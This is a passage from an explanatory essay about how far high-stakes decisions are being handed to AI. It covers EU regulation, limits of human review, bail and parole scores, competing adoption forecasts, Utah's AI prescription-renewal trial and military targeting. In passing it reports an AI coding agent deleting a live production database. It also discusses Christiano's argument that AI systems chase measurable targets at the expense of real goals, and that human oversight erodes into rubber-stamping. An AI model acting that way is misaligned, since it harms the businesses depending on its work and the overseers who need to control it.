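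The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center as high-risk, but not one that handles repair requests or predicts network traffic. Tools used only for cybersecurity are not high-risk either. On this reading, a coding agent that repairs a cloud service would normally fall outside the high-risk list, because the likely harm is a lost service rather than a fire or an injury. The agent could still stop thousands of businesses from working if it deleted the wrong environment.

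Some of the examples in the Commission's draft guidelines are hard to reconcile. The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in an electricity grid's data to support decisions about critical functions, but excludes one that detects anomalies in the grid's data so that a human operator can check them. The difference seems to be how directly the output affects safety. But the second example also relies on the presence of an operator, which seems to conflict with the Commission's view that human involvement does not lower a system's risk class. The final version may resolve this.

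If a coding agent writes the program for a fire alarm, the safety component is the finished program, not the agent. The AI Act does not regulate that program if it contains no AI. The manufacturer would have to meet the ordinary safety rules for alarms, much as an aircraft maker must meet certification standards no matter who writes the code.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for digital products, from baby monitors to computer programs. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, but manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since September 11, 2026. Sonar's *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* explains that the requirements are the same whether a person, an AI assistant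 or an autonomous agent wrote the code. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits if companies worry about compliance, but its reading fits a law that regulates products.

Suppose a company that sells a home router lets an AI agent write an update, and attackers start exploiting a flaw in that update. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, TechInformed (2026) reports. It cannot excuse itself by blaming the agent, because the duty is the same as if an employee had written the update.

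This approach is practical because a product can be tested without knowing whether an AI wrote its code. Nobody can reliably tell, as the Linux developers found when so many contributors ignored their disclosure rule. A law with stricter requirements for AI-written code would encourage companies to hide their use of AI.

This EU law covers products on the market, but agents can do serious damage without producing a faulty product, as the Replit agent did when it deleted a live database. The law also mostly doesn't cover a company's in-house software, though other EU rules require operators of essential services to manage security risks.

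Liability law leaves a similar gap. Under a new EU directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, people can claim compensation for injuries caused by defective software without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. They can also claim for lost data, such as family photographs, unless they used it for professional purposes, so a business like Lemkin's would have to rely on its contract. The United States has no equally broad law on the security of commercial software and depends more on contracts, lawsuits and industry-specific regulators.

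### Can a required human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Most of the rules about decisions depend on a person to notice when the system is wrong. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Reviewers may approve whatever the system recommends, or reject good advice because they have trouble telling it from bad. Green argues that requiring human oversight can also do harm, because it lets an agency defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who signs off, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

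Suppose a benefits system wrongly accuses 100 people of fraud, and an official with two minutes per case clears five of them. The agency has met the legal requirement that a human review every accusation, but 95 innocent people still face penalties. Michigan's MiDAS system came close to this, even when a person was involved.

Judges often override bail scores, so automatic approval seems to be the smaller problem there. But in the mid-Atlantic city, most judges made outcomes worse when they overrode the scores, so a legal power to override does not guarantee better decisions.

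Supporters of human review reply that it can work if reviewers have enough time, information and authority. In 2026 the AI task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan American think tank, published a voluntary framework under which "meaningful" oversight requires all three, along with training, written records and accountability. Many bail judges have the authority but not the time. To meet this standard, their courts would have to hold longer hearings, which cost far more than adding a warning to a form.

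These conditions may be necessary but are not enough. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges in the same court had the same power to overrule the score, but their skill in using it varied widely.

Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a system, the agency would have to produce evidence that the system suits the task and that the planned human review works, and then submit that evidence to public scrutiny. The Council's framework partly matches this proposal. It recommends independent testing and a pilot, and also recommends that agencies publish how often staff override the system and why.

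#### Applying the Council's framework

The framework first rules out systems that make decisions about liberty with no possibility of substantial human review, or that take away a person's right to contest a decision. Louisiana's parole score fails both tests. It could pass only if the state fixed this, for example by letting the parole board hear prisoners with moderate or high scores.

Any tool that influences pretrial release then counts as a "substantial" risk, even if it only advises. The agency compares that risk with the likely benefit. It can use the tool with extra safeguards if the benefit is also substantial, but should generally avoid the tool if the benefit is low. The framework also considers cost and public support. Even so, a county that relied on the Dane County trial alone would struggle to justify adopting the PSA, because the trial found no significant improvement in outcomes,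 though it could have missed a small one.

#### A firm limit

The Center for Justice Innovation, which works on court reform, argues for a stricter rule in *The Do's and Don'ts of AI in the Criminal Justice System* (2026). It says AI is so hard to manage that courts should keep it out of decisions that could drastically change someone's life. Courts could still use it to study their own practices. In Jefferson County, Alabama, researchers used AI to analyze fines and fees and found that these fell disproportionately on low-income and Black communities.

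A firm limit is easier to enforce than a requirement for meaningful oversight, because an inspector can check much more easily whether a court uses a score than whether a judge thought about it. A firm limit also prevents advice from becoming a rule, as Louisiana's parole score did.

But the limit would also block advice that helps people get out, such as the low score that supported Andrew Hundley's parole. Judges working alone also make mistakes, and a ban on scores would not correct them. A one-way rule like the one in Illinois is a compromise, because it lets a low score help a defendant but doesn't let a high score alone justify detention. Judges could still disregard low scores under such a rule, and New York City's judges usually reject advice to release people charged with violent felonies.

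## Will more high-stakes decisions be handed to AI?

The law leaves organizations a lot of room to delegate decisions to AI, so how far they go will depend largely on what they gain and what they risk. One of the two main forecasts is that AI will spread slowly where errors have serious consequences, because of safety concerns, testing and regulation. The other is that organizations will delegate even to systems they doubt, to cut costs, work faster and keep up with competitors.

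### The argument that adoption will stay slow

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the first forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners rearranged them around production lines, which took nearly 40 years.

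For consequential tasks, their argument has four steps:

- A new AI method has little effect until somebody builds it into a product and organizations change their routines to use it.
- Developers improve products by trying them out, which is slow when errors are costly. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each new round of driving had to be safe enough for real roads.
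- The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee what it will do in every situation.
- Regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), enforce caution.

Narayanan and Kapoor base this partly on a list of about 50 uses of predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them. The list includes predicting crime, insurance claims and child abuse. Most of the tools apply decades-old statistical methods to a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods are rare, and none of the tools used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

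This is good evidence that advanced AI spreads slowly, but weaker evidence that institutions are slow to delegate decisions to software. Robodebt, MiDAS and Louisiana's parole score all used simple methods, yet governments gave them more power over people than any court is known to have given a language model. Courts may also use simple formulas less out of caution than because they have little to gain from machine learning, which did barely better than the simple score in the mid-Atlantic bail study.

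Their other main example is a tool from Epic, which sells hospital record systems. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis.

Suppose 100 patients in the test records had sepsis, and doctors had already put 70 of them on antibiotics. A model could identify those 70 from the prescriptions alone and appear to detect 70 percent of cases. But warnings about them would be useless, because their doctors already suspected sepsis. The model could help only if it identified some of the other 30.

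The example supports the claim that complex models are hard to test. It also counts against the forecast, because caution didn't stop hospitals from using the tool for a high-stakes task before these problems came to light.

The two sides also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI in general. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week by early 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons leave out how much people use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. That estimate predates the rapid growth of coding agents.

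Narayanan and Kapoor have since limited their forecast. In a joint article with writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, they agreed in November 2025 that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

### The argument that competition will force delegation

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, so organizations that use it may hit their targets without achieving what the targets stand for. A police force might reduce reported crimes without preventing any crime. Christiano expects people to correct bad targets for a while, until the systems become too complex for them to manage. In his view, a country that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily.

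Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers why people would deploy a system they have reason to distrust. They may receive most of the benefit while others suffer most of the harm, and they may expect a less careful rival to deploy one if they don't.

In an invented example, an AI system saves a company $50 per decision, but one decision in 1,000 causes $100,000 of harm that a person would have avoided. The average harm is $100 per decision, so society as a whole loses $50 each time. If the company pays for all the harm, it will keep its human staff. If it pays for only 30 percent, its average cost is $30, and it gains $20 by delegating. In general, delegation pays if

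saving > λ × p × s,

where p is the extra chance of a harmful failure, s is its severity and λ is the share of the harm that the company pays for. A competitor that delegates can then cut its prices by up to $20 and take the cautious company's customers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to whole societies. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage, and they describe three further pressures. A company can copy an AI system cheaply, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Companies that employ people must follow labor laws and pay payroll taxes that don't apply to AI. And if companies expect AI to take over a job, they stop training people to do it. For example, a software company that hires fewer junior programmers today will have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years, and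 may then have to let agents review the code.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that handing more decisions to AI could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and that dependence would shrink as AI did more of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The narrower claim that competition pushes organizations to use AI doesn't need that assumption, since today's systems are already cheap enough to tempt many of them.

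Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies sometimes race to cut corners on safety, as American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies did when they could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. They argue that such a race ends when regulation makes companies pay that cost, which means raising λ toward 1 in the formula.

They also point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, did better than Cruise, which lost its license, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. These three companies and Tesla, their fourth example, are a small sample, and car crashes are unusually easy to notice and to blame on someone. A company that wrongly refuses people insurance may never face similar consequences.

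Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that if a person has to approve every AI decision, that person will usually become a "rubber stamp" or the organization will lose out to a less safe rival. Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs to keep people in control instead. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can closely oversee AI labor at all, because there will be too much of it and it will be too fast and complex.

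### What happened in courts and software

The two forecasts make different predictions for bail and for code. The table compares them with the situation in 2026.

| | If caution slows adoption | If competition drives it | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Formulas stay simple and judges keep the decision | Busy courts rely on scores, and officials favor whatever they can measure | Formulas are mostly simple and judges often override them, but Louisiana's score can block parole by itself |
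| Ordinary software | Use grows only as fast as teams can reorganize | Companies delegate more and check less | Agents draft over 40 percent of GitHub pull requests, and reviewers are struggling to keep up |
| Aircraft software | Standards stay strict | Companies press regulators to relax them | The same objectives apply whoever writes the code |

Courts mostly fit the first forecast. They don't compete for customers, so a judge who ignores a score doesn't lose business to one who follows it. But Christiano's point about measurement also applies. New arrests are easier to count than needless detentions, which may help explain why New York City's judges followed advice against release in violent felony cases far more often than advice in favor of it. AI didn't create this bias, though, because judges feared blame for releasing people long before courts used scores.

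Ordinary software has changed much faster than the first forecast suggests. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but by September 2026 agents were drafting a large share of all pull requests. Yet Chen and Stratton found no increase in completed tasks in data up to March, as we would expect if companies need years to reorganize around a new tool.

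The evidence on checking is mixed too. Many organizations let agents review their own code, as the competitive argument predicts. But Amazon added approvals after its retail outages, even though they slowed its engineers. Amazon had itself lost millions of orders, so its λ was already high.

The Linux kernel is harder to explain under the first forecast. It is critical software, and its developers adopted AI within a couple of years. No regulator blocked them, and the maintainers could set their own rules.

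### Prescription renewals in Utah

Medicine is a useful third test because it has strict licensing, high stakes and a shortage of staff. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through an AI system from the company Doctronic. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, but the state agreed not to enforce some of its rules against the company during a 12-month trial. Fortune (2026) reports that officials wanted to reduce costs, prevent gaps in medication and help overstretched rural doctors.

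Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) explains how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. The system can't start a new medicine or change a dose.

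The trial delegates more to the system in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the system sends anything, so at first it only makes recommendations. They review the next 1,000 afterward, when the patient may already have the pills. The system then acts alone unless its own rules require it to call a doctor.

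#### How far the trial has gone

Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. A group of medicines needs 1,250 requests to pass both kinds of review, so at most one group could have reached the final stage by then. The AI had therefore replaced far fewer doctors' decisions than the publicity suggested. Perrone (2026) reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that doctors were still reviewing every order. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, thought the system had been too cautious and had referred uncontroversial cases to doctors.

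Doctronic says that its system agreed with doctors 97 percent of the time and that no patient came to harm. The agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors approve renewals. If doctors would approve 95 percent of these requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95 percent of the time while missing every patient who should have been refused.

The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results. Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns, and in each case both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. That is about 2 percent of the renewals reviewed if the clinicians looked at 600, but 13 percent if they looked at only 100.

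#### What the system can't see

Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, are safe only with regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic quotes an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found no evidence in the public documents that the system has access to test results or doctors' notes. Patients tell it whether they have had the right tests, but they may not know or may misremember. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told Perrone that patients' health has often changed when he sees them after six months. The list also includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

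A fair comparison would be with ordinary renewals, not a full medical examination. Doctronic notes in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to medical records, and its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of access against the information doctors usually have when they renew. But a doctor who renews without looking at the chart can still choose to open it.

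#### Who objected, and what the state did

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April asking the state to stop its AI pilot program. Smith said he and his colleagues had learned about the program from the news. The state refused because doctors were still involved in every decision, according to KPCW's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program using AI* (2026). The doctors' involvement was a good reason not to panic in April, but that reason won't apply once the system acts alone.

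Utah has since expanded the program. In October it approved three more trials, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). The trials cover areas such as acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that outsiders will evaluate them. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

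The Utah trial partly supports both forecasts. It is small and proceeds in stages, and the system refers most cases to people or fails to complete them, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But their forecast depends on regulation to slow adoption, and Utah's regulator removed that obstacle before it had evidence that the system renewed prescriptions safely. The only published study of Doctronic's technology was about diagnosis, and the company's own scientists wrote it.

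In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Boyd said his department "draws and redraws" the legal limits on who may do what "all the time". Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services, and the FDA has signaled that it will mostly not intervene. States that compete to attract AI companies could weaken regulation even if no single company has the power to do so.

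It is also unclear who would pay for a serious mistake. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But the company's terms of service cap damages and require private arbitration, according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't settled the question. She considers most of the medicines low risk but warns that one approved use of AI tends to lead quickly to many more.

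### Military targeting

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their forecast because much of it is classified and its dynamics are unusual. The argument that competition will push organizations to hand decisions to AI should be strongest there, since an army that decides too slowly may lose a battle.

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The system combines satellite images and other sensor data on one screen, marks possible targets and helps officers match them with weapons. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an Army unit using Maven aimed to do with about 20 people the work that took about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon raised the spending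 limit on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion in 2025, and NATO bought a version the same year.

Officials say people make the decisions. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI had helped find targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Moore said a person checked the result of every step that involved AI. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is less strict. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't always mean that a person approves each strike.

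An officer's approval is also a weak safeguard if the officer has no time to think. One targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Maven may save time on gathering information rather than on judgment, in which case 45 seconds could be enough. To find out, we would need to know how often officers reject its suggestions and how often those rejections are right, but public figures on either are hard to find.

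Maven's rapid spread therefore fits the competitive argument, but its formal role in decisions does not. The public evidence indicates that it provides information or recommendations, as a bail score does. That evidence is mostly from 2024 and comes from people inside the military, so it can't rule out a greater role now.

### Why some fields delegate more than others

Whether people hand more high-stakes decisions to AI seems to depend on how easily they can test the system, whether they can undo its mistakes, who suffers from those mistakes, and who can refuse to use it.

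| Task | Cheap to test? | Can people undo a mistake? | Who suffers most? | Who can refuse the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Often | Usually | The company and its customers | The company |
| Aircraft software | No | Not after a crash | Passengers and crew | The manufacturer and the regulator |
| Bail | Only for people released | Not time spent in jail | The defendant, or the victim of a new crime | The judge |
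| Parole in Louisiana | Only for people released | Not time spent in prison | The prisoner | Only the legislature |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Partly, by comparison with doctors | If someone notices in time | The patient | The patient and the state |
| Military targeting | Rarely in realistic conditions | No | People near the target | The commander |

Agents took over so much ordinary programming before they reached aircraft because ordinary software is quick to test and changes to it are easy to reverse. A team can run a million checks on a new version of a program overnight and restore the old version if it fails, which nobody can do with an aircraft landing.

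But they don't explain why Louisiana delegated more to its parole score than any other court or parole system in this comparison. The score is hard to test on the people it keeps in prison, and nobody can give them back the lost years. Prisoners suffer most of the harm from its mistakes and can't refuse to be scored, while the officials who adopted it face almost no consequences when it wrongly keeps someone in prison. With Robodebt and MiDAS, too, the people affected were powerless and the officials were slow to face consequences.

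Caution therefore seems to slow the handover of decisions to AI mainly when the people who would be harmed by a mistake, or someone acting for them, can refuse it. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software, but a regulator does it for them and the manufacturer could lose a great deal of money if the aircraft crashes, whereas welfare claimants in Michigan had neither protection.

Judges and doctors who can refuse to use AI can also slow its adoption for reasons other than safety. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' fears for their income. That doesn't answer doctors' warnings about missing blood tests, which are specific and plausible. But judges and doctors have jobs and status to protect, and their resistance would slow adoption even if the system were safer than they are.

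This explanation is tentative because it rests on a handful of cases whose outcomes we already know, and with four factors to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits each case. If it is right, delegation should grow fastest where testing is easy, and where an official can use a system to deny something to people who have little power to object. It should grow slowest where a professional can refuse to use the system and would take the blame for its mistakes.

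### What would count against each forecast

Supporters of either forecast could reinterpret it to fit almost any event, so testing the forecasts requires choosing the tasks and dates in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that a task AI took over quickly was never high-consequence. Kulveit and colleagues give no date by which competition must lead people to hand decisions to AI, so they could say that any task people still control will be handed over eventually.

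Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption would look much weaker if, by 2030, several states let AI prescribe drugs without review before independent studies had shown it to be safe. It would also look much weaker if an aviation regulator accepted flight-control code that neither a person nor a qualified tool had checked, or if ordinary courts let a language model detain people without a judge. A single small trial would not be enough, since they expect experiments. Their view of regulation would also be in doubt if a serious accident happened and lawmakers left the rules unchanged.

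The competitive argument would look weak if organizations still declined to delegate after rules and costs stopped being obstacles. For example, hospitals in Texas and Wyoming might be free to use AI prescribing, find it cheaper and still keep doctors in charge for years. The argument would also look weak if software companies with strict human review kept their market share against rivals without it, or if reviewers kept rejecting as many bad changes while agents produced ten times as much code.

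Measuring how much of each task is delegated would be more informative than counting AI systems, because a court may buy a risk-scoring tool and ignore its scores. The useful measures for each task are the highest degree of delegation in use, the share of cases it covers, how often people override the system and how long they spend on each case. Overrides could fall because the system has improved or because people have stopped checking its output. An independent review of the cases would find fewer errors if the system had improved, and at least as many as before if people had stopped checking.

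Utah will provide some early evidence. Its agreement with Doctronic runs for only 12 months, and either side can end it at any time, so the state must soon decide whether to continue. Removing the doctors' review while safety data are still limited would support the competitive argument. Keeping it until the volunteer clinicians have finished and someone has followed up the patients would support Narayanan and Kapoor's.
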